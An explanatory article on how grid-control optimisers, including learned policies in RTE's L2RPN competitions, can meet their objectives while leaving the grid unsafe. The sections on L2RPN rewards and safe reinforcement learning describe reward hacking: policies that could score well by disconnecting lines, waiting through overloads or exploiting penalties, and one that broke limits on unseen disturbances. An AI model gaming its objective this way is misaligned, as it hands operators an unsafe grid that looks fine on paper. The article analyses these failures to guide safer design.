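# Safety failures of goal-directed optimisers in electricity grid control

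## Which parts of an electricity system do optimisers control, and what is a safe state?

An electricity grid is a network of generators, lines, transformers and customers that must stay in physical balance every second. Control-room staff supervise it, but software makes many of the routine choices, such as how hard each power station runs, when a battery charges and what voltage a solar farm holds. Much of this software consists of optimisers, which are automated components that choose actions to maximise or minimise a stated quantity, called the objective, such as cost, profit, energy losses or the loading of power lines. A safety failure of an optimiser, which requires no broken equipment or attacker, occurs when the optimiser's actions serve its objective but leave the grid with overloaded lines, voltages out of range, or so little margin that one ordinary fault would cause a blackout.

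Engineers have relied on optimisers for decades, mostly conventional mathematical ones. Neural networks and language models are newer, and most of the evidence about how they fail comes from simulated grids.

### Balance and frequency

Power lines store almost no energy, so generation must equal consumption plus losses at every moment. Frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, indicates whether they balance. It is nominally 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, and it falls when there is too little generation and rises when there is too much. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), a primer for machine-learning researchers, the whole grid will probably collapse if frequency moves about 2 Hz from its nominal value.

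The link between balance and frequency is mechanical. The generators in conventional power stations spin in step with the grid. If one station drops out, customers go on drawing the same power, and the missing energy comes out of the motion of the machines that remain, which slow down. Engineers describe this store of energy with an inertia constant, H: the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could supply their full rated power from their motion alone. If S is the size of the system, the store at nominal frequency is H × S, and it varies with the square of the speed. For small deviations that gives

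rate of change of frequency = f₀ × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the nominal frequency and ΔP is generation minus demand. Take a 50 Hz grid with 40,000 MW of machines and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, and let it lose a 1,000 MW power station. Frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1,000 ÷ (2 × 4 × 40,000), or about 0.16 Hz per second. Now replace half the spinning plant with solar farms and batteries, whose electronic converters (inverters) add no inertia unless someone designs them to. H falls to 2 and the rate doubles to 0.31 Hz per second. With no correction at all, the first grid would be 2 Hz low in about 13 seconds and the second in a little over 6. Reserves normally step in well before that, so the formula describes only the opening moments of a disturbance. But it does show why this part of the job belongs to automatic equipment. A person could hardly read the alarm in the time available.

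### Voltage, line limits and protection

Voltage is roughly the electrical counterpart of water pressure. Kelly and colleagues give a working range of 90% to 110% of the nominal value. Frequency is nearly the same across an interconnected grid, but voltage varies from place to place and depends on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but raises or lowers voltage (measured in Mvar). Motors absorb reactive power, generators and inverters can supply or absorb it, and lines and cables do one or the other depending on how heavily they are loaded. A shortage lowers the local voltage and, in extreme cases, makes it fall uncontrollably, which is called voltage collapse. A surplus, common when cables carry little power at night, raises voltage until equipment disconnects to avoid damage. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so a surplus in one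 region is little help to another.

Heat limits how much current a line can carry. Heating rises with the square of the current, so 10% more current means 21% more heat. A hot conductor expands and sags, and if it sags far enough, the current jumps to a tree or the ground. Line loading is the flow on a line divided by the maximum it may carry continuously, so a line with a loading above 1 is overloaded. A short overload rarely disconnects a line immediately, so operators usually have some time to correct it.

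Power divides among all the available paths according to their impedance, the opposition each offers to alternating current, so operators cannot choose which line it takes. If two lines, each rated at 100 MW, run side by side and the first has half the impedance of the second, the first carries two-thirds of the power. It reaches its limit when the pair carries 150 MW, while the second line carries only 50 MW. To relieve the first line, operators have to change where power enters the network or how the network is laid out.

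Protection relays are the fastest automatic devices in the system. To protect equipment, a relay measures current, voltage or frequency at one point and opens a circuit breaker when the reading crosses a set threshold, often within milliseconds. When a relay disconnects ("trips") a line, the power on that line moves immediately to the remaining paths, where it may overload another line and trip that one too. This process, called a cascade, can continue without a second fault. Relays also disconnect generators when frequency or voltage strays too far from normal, so a shortage of generation can cause a larger one. As a last resort, other relays cut off blocks of customers to reduce demand to match supply.

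### The N-1 rule

A grid can be in danger even when all its readings are normal, because losing one line can overload another. Operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the sudden loss of any single line, generator or transformer. For example, two identical parallel lines rated at 100 MW each have a combined rating of 200 MW, but the N-1 rule limits them to 100 MW in total, because if either line is lost, the other must carry everything. If they carried 150 MW in total, each would run at 75% of its rating and a display of present line loadings would show no problem, but losing one line would push the other to 150% of its rating.

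A safe state is one in which frequency, voltages and line loadings are within limits and would stay within them after the loss of any one element. Kelly and colleagues express this as two requirements, one for the normal state and one for the "contingency state" that follows a loss. They add that when operators take a line out for maintenance, the remaining network has to meet the standard for the entire outage, including the daily peak in demand. The standard does not guarantee that the system will stay within limits after two losses in quick succession.

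When the grid leaves this state, or is about to, operators have four main remedies, which Kelly and colleagues list from cheapest to most expensive: switching lines in or out, splitting or joining busbars (the heavy conductors where lines meet inside a substation), changing the output of generators, and disconnecting customers. Good options for the first two are hard to find because a sizeable network has far too many combinations of switches to simulate in real time. Operators therefore rely on experience, and Kelly and colleagues present the flexibility this leaves unused as a main reason to try machine learning.

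### What every optimiser has

Every optimiser on the grid has an objective, some constraints, a model of the grid, measurements that tell it the present situation, and a set of actions. (A constraint is a limit that a chosen action must respect. A penalty only makes breaking the limit costly.) A small example shows all five together. Put a power station that costs $20 per MWh at one end of the two identical lines. At the other end put a town that needs 150 MW and a second power station that costs $60 per MWh. An optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest generator settings that satisfy the network's physical limits, has this to solve:

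minimise 20a + 60b, subject to a + b = 150 and a ÷ 2 ≤ 100

The actions are a and b, the outputs of the two stations. The 150 MW is a measurement, and the model is the assumption that the lines share the flow equally. The cheapest solution takes all 150 MW from the cheap station, for $3,000 an hour. The N-1 rule adds the constraint a ≤ 100, because either line might have to carry the whole flow alone. The cheapest solution is then 100 MW from the cheap station and 50 MW from the expensive one, for $5,000 an hour. Security therefore costs $2,000 an hour in this example, and an optimiser without the N-1 constraint will save that money every hour until a line trips. Engineers call the problem with this constraint a security-constrained optimal power flow.

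How the optimiser's output is used also matters. In an advisory arrangement, a person reads the recommendation and decides what to do. In a closed loop, the optimiser's commands change the grid without a person approving each step, and the changed grid feeds into its next decision. The two arrangements are less distinct in practice, because an operator who has two minutes and no way to check a recommendation will tend to accept it.

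### Kinds of optimiser and their timescales

| Task | Timescale | What the optimiser sets | Usual objective | Usual kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency control | Seconds to minutes | Output of generators and batteries | Smallest frequency error | Feedback controller |
| Voltage control | Seconds to hours | Reactive power, transformer settings | Smallest voltage error, lowest losses | Feedback controller or mathematical program |
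| Real-time dispatch | Minutes | Output of generators | Lowest cost | Mathematical program |
| Day-ahead market | A day | Which power stations start | Lowest cost | Mathematical program |
| Line switching | Minutes to days | Layout of the network | Lowest line loading | Human judgement; learned policies in research |
| Battery and charging fleets | Seconds to a day | Charging and discharging | The owner's profit or bill | Mathematical program or learned policy |

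A grid operator or utility typically chooses what dispatch minimises, but in the last row the owner of the battery fleet chooses the objective and may have no duty to consider line loadings.

A mathematical program, such as the optimal power flow above, has an explicit objective and constraints, and a solver solves the problem anew each time. A correct solution satisfies every listed constraint, so the dangers are that the list omits a necessary constraint or that the model does not match the real grid. Solving can also be too slow. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that its security-constrained calculation is so slow that staff have to limit the scope of their real-time studies.

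Feedback controllers measure an error and act to reduce it, without solving an optimisation problem. A generator governor with a typical setting of 4% raises output by a tenth of the machine's rating for every 0.2 Hz that the frequency of a 50 Hz grid falls. A slower controller, automatic generation control, then adjusts the output of power stations until frequency returns to its target. Both count as optimisers because they are designed to drive a stated error towards zero. They rely little on a model of the grid, but engineers tune them for a certain grid stiffness, and that tuning no longer matches a grid that has lost half its inertia.

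A learned policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps measurements to actions. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning. Each action receives a number, the reward, and training searches by trial and error for the policy with the largest expected total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Engineers cannot allow trial and error on a live grid, so they train policies in a simulator. The French transmission operator RTE began a series of public competitions using simulated grids. In the 2019 round, as Kelly and colleagues describe it, the policies changed the layout of a network with 14 substations. A policy that let the network fail scored zero, and otherwise the score rose as line loadings fell. Several teams produced policies that coped. The 2020 round moved to 118 substations and added control of generators,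 but the simulator still handled voltage and the overall balance of supply and demand, so success concerned only line loading, one of the three quantities that define a safe state. Kelly and colleagues also observe that a reward designed by hand may train a better policy than the true score does, so policies often learn to maximise a substitute for the real goal.

A surrogate is a neural network that imitates a slower calculation, such as an optimal power flow. It becomes part of an optimiser once its output helps to choose an action. The best-funded current example is GridFM, which a large consortium led by Brookhaven National Laboratory is developing. Hendrik Hamann, the project's principal investigator, says in Brookhaven's *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit* that the model learns to predict the physics of the grid from voltages, power and frequency,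 and that it has shown the potential to speed up some analyses by up to 1,000 times. The faster answers are approximate, and how closely they satisfy the equations depends on the surrogate's training, whereas a solver works to a tolerance its users choose.

Language-model agents, the newest kind, take instructions in ordinary language and carry them out by calling other software, such as a forecasting tool or a power-flow program. ERCOT suggests they could help operators in an emergency, for example by recommending that the operator disconnect some customers. It also lists their weaknesses for this work, including scarce training data about power systems, missing safety guardrails and poor adaptation to physical principles. It concludes that they suit a supporting role under expert oversight.

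### What operators use in 2025 and 2026

The optimisers with the most authority over real grids are conventional. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, oversees about 1,250 generating units for more than 27 million customers. Its security-constrained economic dispatch, a mathematical program, runs roughly every five minutes and sends each unit a new target without a person approving each one. Governors and automatic generation control also run in closed loop, both in Texas and on almost every other large grid.

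By August 2025 ERCOT was using machine learning outside this core, in two forecasting tools, one for the energy left in the state's batteries and one for large customers that can vary their demand. Both forecast from two hours to a week ahead, and they are advisory, since staff consult them to analyse market problems. A third tool, still in development at that date, was designed to detect abnormal market prices. ERCOT was building it because most such anomalies came from erroneous data going into the dispatch program, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months under the existing manual rules. Using machine learning to speed up the security-constrained calculation itself was only a possibility.

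NextEra Energy, the parent of Florida Power and Light, has moved AI closer to dispatch. Its Grid Composer platform, which runs on Google's software for building AI agents, covers the Florida utility's generating fleet and compares manual dispatch decisions with an AI-optimised alternative. According to POWER Magazine's *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, the company built the first version in under 12 weeks and says the tool saved customers more than $20 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. The company gave no matching figure for security margins. The comparison with manual decisions suggests that people still make the dispatch decisions, but it is unclear from NextEra's public account whether any of the optimised settings reach power stations automatically.

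Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, is at an earlier stage. It is working with Google on a weather model to improve its demand forecasts. Its chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, told the same event that a one-degree error can shift the utility's needs by about 100 MW and cost up to $100,000 an hour on the coldest day. The savings from better forecasts are still only expected, and a separate financial planning tool had not yet run in production. According to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, Wilson also said that the utility would use AI agents to "execute multi-step processes autonomously" while people remained accountable, but Santee Cooper declined to say which processes.

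Some optimisers act on the customer's side of the meter. Emerald AI sells software that turns a utility's request to reduce demand into targets for a data centre's computing, cooling, batteries and backup generators. The company told Utility Dive that utilities "retain full dispatch authority" and that both parties agree the terms beforehand, with the utility defining the size, notice and duration of each reduction and the data centre setting minimum levels that protect its critical work.

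In the United States, much of the public research money comes through the Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science programme that the Department of Energy launched in November 2025. Its grid projects lean towards planning, where engineers have months to catch a bad answer. Brookhaven National Laboratory aims for GridFM to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, chiefly to study where new demand can connect (*Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid*). POWER Magazine reported that the department is also developing an agent-based tool to find errors in applications to connect to the grid, 80% to 90% of which grid operators consider deficient. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) describes a machine-learning project on connection planning by ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

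Other Genesis projects concern day-to-day operation. A team led by Arizona State University plans an AI that would assess stresses such as extreme weather and suggest solutions to grid operators (KJZZ, *ASU researchers to lead team that wants to build AI*, 2026). The tool would be advisory and is still at the research stage. The University of Alaska Fairbanks leads a project on real-time optimisation for Alaskan utilities, according to the project list on the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Genesis Mission* page.

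None of these announcements describes a neural network that sets generators or switches lines with no person involved. That is weak evidence that no such system exists, because utilities do not have to publish what they run. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that utilities were using AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, and that outputs nobody can audit were holding back wider use. When the New York Public Service Commission opened an inquiry in September 2026, it ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI systems, after concluding that the actual extent of their use "remains unclear". The commission's definition of an AI system covers predictions, recommendations and decisions, so the number of systems a utility lists will mean little unless the utility also states which of the three each system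 makes.

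## How can an optimiser satisfy its objective and still make the grid unsafe?

An optimiser ranks its available actions by a single number, the value of its objective. A danger that does not change this number has no effect on the choice, and one that changes it only slightly can be outweighed by a saving. Designers can cause this in three ways. They may leave out a limit, as in the two-line example, where an optimiser without the N-1 constraint saved $2,000 an hour. They may replace a limit with a penalty that is smaller than the saving from breaking it. Or they may choose an objective that is easy to measure and usually improves as the grid becomes safer, but not in every state. In each case the optimiser may be working perfectly, so checking that it has found the true optimum will not reveal the fault.

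### When a penalty is worth paying

Suppose a town needs 150 megawatts (MW). A remote power station sells at €20 per megawatt-hour over a single line rated at 100 MW, and a local station sells at €80. The cheapest dispatch within the line's rating takes 100 MW from the remote station and 50 MW from the local one, for €6,000 an hour. Each further megawatt bought remotely instead of locally saves €60 an hour. If the designer leaves the rating out of the optimiser's constraints, the optimiser buys all 150 MW remotely for €3,000 an hour, and the line runs at 150% of its rating.

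Now let the designer charge p euros an hour for each megawatt of overload. With an overload of x, the hourly cost is

6,000 − 60x + px, for x between 0 and 50

This is linear in x, so the cheapest point is at one end of the range. If p is below 60, the optimiser chooses the full 50 MW overload, as if there were no limit. If p is above 60, it chooses no overload and the line carries exactly 100 MW. Economists call the €60 the line's shadow price, which is what one more megawatt of capacity would save. A linear penalty works as a limit as long as it exceeds the shadow price, but the shadow price changes with the market. If the designer sets p at €100 and the local station's price rises to €140 on a cold evening, each megawatt of overload saves €120, and the optimiser chooses the full 50 MW overload when the grid is probably already under strain.

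Even a penalty large enough to keep the planned flow within the line's 100 MW limit does not provide a safety margin. Nothing in the objective makes 95 MW better than 100 MW, so the optimiser can plan to run the line at its limit. If the town then draws 2 MW more than forecast and the remote station supplies it, the line is overloaded. A hard constraint at 100 MW has the same defect. A designer who wants a margin has to set the limit below 100 MW.

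Many designers prefer a quadratic penalty, which is mild for small breaches and severe for large ones. If an overload of x MW incurs a penalty of 3x², the hourly cost becomes 6,000 − 60x + 3x², which is lowest at an overload of 10 MW. The optimiser accepts a €300 penalty to save €600, because the first megawatt of overload saves €60 and adds only €3 of penalty. With a penalty of kx² the overload is 30 ÷ k MW, so raising k reduces the overload, but no finite k eliminates it.

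Penalties are still useful because they guarantee that the solver returns an answer even when no dispatch can satisfy every constraint. If the local station could supply only 30 MW, for example, no dispatch would both meet demand and keep the line within its limit. A solver with hard constraints would then return no answer, just when the control room needed one.

The designer could instead replace the overload penalty with a price on the blackout that an overload might cause. Suppose the 10 MW overload is worth €600 an hour and adds a 1 in 100,000 chance per hour of a blackout. The expected cost per hour is then the price of the blackout divided by 100,000, so the optimiser accepts the overload unless the blackout is priced above €60 million. Over a year of continuous overload, the chance of a blackout from this cause is about 8%. The threshold also depends on a probability that nobody can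 measure from experience, since one blackout would take more than eleven years of overload on average. The threshold would be €6 million if the true hourly probability were 1 in 10,000, and €600 million if it were 1 in a million.

### When a stand-in parts from safety

*Learning to control in power systems* (Dobbe, Hidalgo-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) builds on existing classifications of AI accidents to examine four concrete safety problems that arise when a grid controller learns. It works through these problems and ways to reduce them in two case studies, one on frequency regulation and one on controlling a distribution system (the lower-voltage network that delivers power to customers). It also gives guidelines for treating safety risks as a central part of the design.

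In the thesis *Learning and Control Systems for the Integration of Renewable Energy*, Hidalgo-Gonzalez (2020) sought one simple frequency controller for a grid whose inertia changes as solar and wind output varies. Hidalgo-Gonzalez computed the ideal controller for each level of inertia, then fitted a single fixed controller to those examples. Closeness to the examples was a stand-in for good control, and a controller can match them closely without keeping the grid stable. On a simulated network of twelve nodes, Hidalgo-Gonzalez could guarantee stability at low inertia by adding virtual inertia, a control term that makes inverters respond to frequency changes as a spinning machine would.

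### What the L2RPN rewards pay for

The largest public collection of objectives for grid control comes from RTE's Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions. Kelly and colleagues described the aim of the 2020 round as cost-effective control "while keeping people and equipment safe from harm". A simulator cannot score that aim directly, so each team trained its policy on a quantity that was easier to compute.

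The first such reward predates the competitions. In *Design and implementation of an environment*, a report on an early version of the simulator, Lerousseau (2018) considered counting the overloaded lines but rejected the idea because a count treats a line at 99% as perfect and a line at 101% as a failure, and doesn't show how heavily the other lines are loaded. Lerousseau instead chose the negative sum of squared line loadings and added terms for cutting off customers, the cost of each action and the distance from a reference layout.

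The squared sum can also reward an overload. Two lines at 80% give 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28, while one at 105% and another at 10% give about 1.11, which is penalised less. A less obvious problem is that this term is negative at every step. In Lerousseau's demonstration on a four-substation grid, one uneventful step scored −2.468. If later rewards count for 1% less at each step, running such a grid indefinitely scores about −247. The simulation ends when a customer loses supply, so if the penalty for that were only −100, a policy would score higher by causing a blackout immediately. Lerousseau left the size of that penalty for later tuning.

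The standard L2RPN reward avoids this problem. In the code of Grid2Op, the open-source simulator behind the later competitions, the reward ranges from zero for a failed grid to the number of lines, so survival never lowers the total. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) collects the many variants that teams then designed, along with the results. The table gives the main ones, where ρ is the loading of a line and ρmax is the highest loading on the grid. Most teams added a separate penalty for losing the grid. The entries in the last column are possibilities worked out from the formulas.

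| Reward at each step | Who used it | Behaviour it could favour |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over lines of 1 − ρ², or zero for an overloaded line | A joint winner in 2019 | Letting one overload grow while relieving other lines |
| 2 − ρmax, or 2 − 2ρmax from 95% loading upwards | Second place in a 2020 contest | Loading every other line up to the level of the worst |
| Consumption ÷ generation, minus 0.9 | Winner, spring 2020 | Overloading a line with low resistance, which wastes little energy |
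| Weighted mix of overloads, costs, spare capacity and distance from a reference layout | Third place in two 2020 contests | Staying near the reference layout when another is safer |
| A number that shrinks with ρmax and with each disconnected line | Winner, 2022 | Disconnecting an overloaded line instead of relieving it |
| The ρmax reward plus 4 points for taking no action | Winner, 2023 | Waiting while a line is overloaded |
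| 1 for surviving | A 2022 study outside the competitions | Running lines at 99% of their limits |

The reward in the first row gives zero for a line at either 101% or 150% of its limit. Once a line is over its limit, a policy gains nothing in that step by reducing the overload unless it can remove the overload entirely. The third-placed team in spring 2020 fixed this by subtracting 50 times the excess loading, so a 20% overload reduced the reward by 10 points per step.

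The same formula can also reward a policy for making the grid less secure. Suppose two lines feed a town that takes 90 MW. The first is rated at 100 MW and carries 60 MW, and the second is rated at 300 MW and carries 30 MW. Either could carry the whole 90 MW, so the arrangement meets the N-1 rule, and it scores 0.64 + 0.99 = 1.63. If a policy disconnects the first line, the second runs at 30% of its rating and scores 0.91, while the disconnected line scores 1 because it carries nothing. The total rises to 1.91 even though the town now depends on a single line.

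The 2022 winner's reward includes a penalty for disconnected lines, but it is too small to prevent something similar. The reward is e to the power −(u + 0.5n), where n is the number of lines out of service. When no line is overloaded, u is the highest line loading, ρmax, minus 0.5 (or zero if that is negative). Otherwise, u is the sum of the overloaded lines' loadings. A single line at 110% gives a reward of 0.33. If the policy disconnects that line and the next worst rises to 95%, the reward is 0.39. The immediate reward improves whenever the remaining lines stay within their ratings, however little margin they have left. The team's learned component could only split busbars, so it could not directly disconnect a line to raise its reward.

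The 2023 winner's reward gives a larger bonus for inaction than any single action can earn. In a step where a line is at 120%, doing nothing scores 4 − 0.4 = 3.6, while an action that brings the worst line down to 60% scores 1.4. Acting can still earn more over later steps, because an overloaded line soon disconnects, and a policy that loses the grid loses 10 points and all later reward. The team won, so the bonus probably did it little harm.

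None of these behaviours is a documented exploit. In their discussion of the rewards, van der Sar and colleagues report no entry that scored well by sacrificing the grid's safety. One likely reason is that the teams restricted what their policies could do. On the two larger grids, most entries let the learned component choose from fewer than 3% of the possible busbar arrangements, and nearly all used it only when a line was close to its limit. Fixed rules reconnected lines, and many entries simulated a proposed action before taking it.

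*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) documents such cases, known as reward hacking, in other fields, including simulated road traffic and COVID response. It reports that a policy's true performance can drop abruptly and with little warning, and it proposes automatic detectors for the start of the drop. The absence of exploits among tightly restricted grid policies is therefore weak evidence about what a more capable optimiser with more freedom would do.

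### Does the choice of reward matter in practice?

Van der Sar and colleagues trained policies on six different rewards in a simulated grid with 14 substations, using the same standard learning algorithm for each. All six policies kept the grid running for between 84% and 89% of the time steps. One policy received 1 point for each step survived, so its reward gave it no information about line loading, but it did as well as the rest. The researchers conclude that the choice of reward had minimal effect.

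That conclusion fits the results from the undisturbed grid better than it fits the others. When policies trained against an opponent that attacks lines were run without it, survival ranged from 45% to 74%, depending on the reward. With the opponent present in the final test, no policy completed a run, and average survival fell to between 4% and 6%, whatever the reward.

The last result is relevant to the N-1 rule, which none of the rewards in the table includes. Lerousseau left it out because checking the loss of each of the 118-substation grid's 186 lines would take 186 extra power-flow calculations at every step. The competition rules do not require N-1 security either, and the organisers added the opponent in 2020 to push teams towards more secure behaviour. A policy can therefore do well on every measure in a calm simulation and still be almost unable to withstand the loss of lines. The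 rewards do not fully explain this weakness, however. A greedy search, which simulated every permitted action and took the best, survived every calm run but lasted only 9% of the time under attack, so this small grid may be close to unmanageable in those conditions.

One available remedy is N1Reward, a ready-made reward in Grid2Op. The 2023 winners instead dealt with lost lines outside the reward, by including in their list of permitted actions those that best limited the damage from a possible attack.

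### Safe in training, unsafe in testing

Reinforcement learning applies a penalty only during training, whereas the solver for a mathematical program applies it on every run. The trained policy does not calculate the penalty when it chooses an action, so the penalty affects its behaviour in a new situation only if what it learned from the training situations carries over.

Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, show how this can fail. They simulated frequency control on a small grid with three conventional generators, three controllable inverter-based sources such as batteries, and three loads that varied at random. They set a limit of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, on rotor angle, which is how far a generator's rotor runs ahead of or behind its normal position. Generators whose angles drift too far apart can fall out of step.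 They then trained a policy whose objective combined control costs with a penalty proportional to the total breach of this limit.

The policy broke the limit early in training but stopped doing so with enough training, and a reviewer of the training record would have thought it had learned to respect the limit. When Tabas and Zhang then ran it on a new sequence of disturbances, it broke the limit again. A second policy stayed within the limit from the same starting point and under the same disturbances. It had a safety filter, which converts each command into one that keeps the grid within limits.

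The paper's explanation is that training covers only a limited number of disturbances and that a neural network's behaviour between them is hard to guarantee. Training lasted 200 episodes of 100 steps, with each step representing 0.05 seconds, or under 17 minutes of simulated operation in total. A disturbance pattern that occurs in one episode in a thousand would have an 82% chance of never appearing in that training. More training would cover more patterns, though rarer ones would still be missed.

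The weight of the penalty was also hard to set. If it is too low, the policy has little incentive to stay within the limit, and if it is too high, training may not settle on a good policy. Tabas and Zhang chose a middle value by hand. They tested only one example on a simplified linear model, which shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

### Do constrained learning methods solve the problem?

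Researchers who work on safe reinforcement learning have a direct reply: stop treating limits as prices. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, describe methods that optimise the operating objective while keeping actions and states within safety constraints. A common formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, which researchers have applied to voltage control, as *Power System CBFs* (2026) notes. The policy must maximise its expected total reward subject to a second condition:

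expected total violation ≤ d

where d is a budget that the designer sets. Many of these methods still use a penalty internally, but they adjust its weight automatically. The weight rises while the average violation exceeds the budget and falls when there is room to spare.

This improves on a hand-picked weight. In the example of the town and the remote power station, such a method would find the €60 threshold without anyone working it out. If the saving doubled to €120, further training would raise the weight to match.

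A limit on expected overload restricts only the average, so it can allow a large overload in a single hour. If the optimiser in that example is allowed 1 MW of overload on average, it could run the line 1 MW over its rating every hour, which is nearly harmless. It could also run the line 50 MW over in one hour out of fifty and stay within the rating otherwise. Both plans average 1 MW of overload and save €60 an hour on average, so the method does not favour the nearly harmless one. Tabas and Zhang note more generally that methods which guarantee safety only in expectation do not rule out violations in every situation.

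A budget of zero does not rule out violations, because the method has to estimate the average violation from training runs. A violation can never be negative, so a true average of exactly zero would mean that violations never happen. But the policy in Tabas and Zhang's experiment had already stopped breaking the limit by the end of its training. A constrained method would also have measured no violations at that stage, so it would not have raised the weight. The failure came from a disturbance outside the training set, which changing how the method sets the weight does not address.

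Another option is to constrain the worst cases instead of the average. In the example with the 1 MW budget, the average overload in the worst 1% of hours is 1 MW under the steady plan and 50 MW under the erratic one, so a limit on that figure distinguishes them. To use such a limit, a learning method has to estimate the full distribution of outcomes. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) observes that nearly all the basic learning methods in power distribution work track only the expected return, which leaves out rare, severe events. It adds that methods which learn the full distribution are still largely unexplored there. These methods would also need enough rare events in training.

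The same paper criticises safe-learning methods for protecting only the finished policy and not preventing violations during training. Existing studies train their controllers in simulators, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control* (2024) notes, and a violation there harms no equipment. But the criticism applies fully to a controller that keeps learning after it is connected to a real grid.

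Constrained learning therefore deals well with a badly chosen penalty weight and partly with rare events, but it does not enforce a limit that the designer never listed. In the earlier example of two parallel lines, a perfect constrained learner given the line ratings as constraints, but no N-1 rule, would still send the whole 150 MW over those lines.

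## What goes wrong when the optimiser's picture of the grid is wrong?

An optimiser with the right objective and every necessary constraint can still overload a line, because it checks those constraints against a model and measurements rather than the grid itself. Suppose one of the two parallel lines in the earlier example, each rated at 100 MW, is out for repair but the database still lists it as in service. The optimiser sends 100 MW to the town, calculates that each line is loaded to 50%, and finds that the plan meets the N-1 rule. In reality, one line carries all 100 MW, and if it trips, the town loses that supply.

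### What simplified power-flow models leave out

The equations that govern an alternating-current (AC) grid are nonlinear and slow to solve in large numbers, so most market and dispatch programs use a simplification called the DC optimal power flow. Despite its name, it models an AC grid. It assumes that lines have negligible resistance, that every voltage is at its nominal value, and that the voltage angle (the position of the voltage wave in its cycle) differs only slightly between the two ends of a line. The flow on a line is then proportional to the difference in angle, and the problem becomes linear. The simplified model leaves out losses, reactive power and voltage limits.

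The omission affects line loading as well as voltage, because heating depends on current. With all quantities expressed as fractions of their rated or nominal values,

current = √(P² + Q²) ÷ V

where P is the ordinary (active) power on the line, Q is the reactive power and V is the voltage. Suppose P is 0.95, Q is 0.30 and V is 0.95. The simplified model shows a loading of 95%. The true current is 105% of the rating.

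*Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (Baker, 2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, no solution of the simplified problem satisfies the full equations. The simplified model sets total generation equal to total demand, but any real grid carrying power has losses, so generation must exceed demand. Baker also shows that correcting the total for losses does not remove the mismatch, and that the gap widens as the grid becomes more heavily loaded. On the real grid, some generator has to supply the missing power, and if none can, customers may lose supply.

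Grid operators know this and correct for it. *A Linear Outer Approximation of Line Losses* (2021) describes how they feed the market result into a full power-flow calculation, and how staff override some of the market's decisions when that calculation finds no workable operating point. *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility* (Johnson and Shin, 2026) estimated the smallest correction needed on a public collection of test grids. On average, it involved adjusting generators that make up 15.6% of total capacity, and it raised costs by 1.10% compared with solving the full problem from the start. In today's markets, this model error therefore mostly costs money, but it would become a safety problem if an optimiser's output reached the power stations without the correction.

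### Missing, late and wrong data

Even perfect equations need the right numbers, as ERCOT found with its price anomalies. Pan, Lee and colleagues note in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) that the exact electrical properties of a network are often unknown or hard to estimate.

Small generators that nobody measures cause a less visible error. Suppose a town's customers use 150 MW and their rooftop solar panels supply 40 MW of that. The meter at the substation shows 110 MW, and the optimiser treats that as the town's demand. If cloud cuts the panels' output by three-quarters, metered demand rises by 30 MW although no customer has switched anything on. A forecast based on past demand will miss this unless it also models the weather. The N-1 check will miss it too, because the panels are not on the list of generators the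 grid might lose.

Late readings are most dangerous in feedback control, because the controller may keep correcting an error that no longer exists. If a line carries 50 MW too much and the controller shifts 10 MW elsewhere in each cycle, the excess is gone after five cycles. But if the meter has frozen on its last value, as one did in continental Europe in January 2019, the controller still receives a reading that is 50 MW too high and keeps shifting power. After twelve cycles it has shifted 120 MW, 70 MW more than it should have.

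*Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (Hu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much a modest error in estimated demand can shorten a grid's survival. The simulation used a simplified network of 36 substations with one large battery, and a fixed rule set generation to match the controller's estimate of demand. True demand drifted randomly away from the forecast. In one set of runs the controller received only the forecast, in another it received a forecast corrected by noisy measurements, and in a third it received the true demand. The grid survived for an average of 1,337, 2,261 and 2,540 five-minute steps respectively. The correction reduced the error in total demand by only about 21%, yet average survival rose by 69%.

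The ratio is probably not typical, because there were only 15 scenarios, their results varied widely, and errors accumulated in the battery until it was full or empty. In a related test, a rule that also steered the battery back towards half charge completed all five runs, whereas the plain rule with the same perfect information often failed before the end. Part of the damage from wrong data therefore occurred because the controller had no way to recover from it.

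### Why optimising makes model error worse

Suppose an optimiser compares 100 ways of switching a network, and every one of them would truly load the critical line to 95%. Its model predicts these loadings with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The optimiser picks the option with the lowest prediction. The lowest of 100 such predictions lies, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations below the mean, so

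expected prediction for the chosen option = 95 − 2.51 × 3 ≈ 87.5%

After the switching, the line is at 95% of capacity, as it would have been under any other option. The operator expected 12.5 percentage points of spare capacity but has 5.

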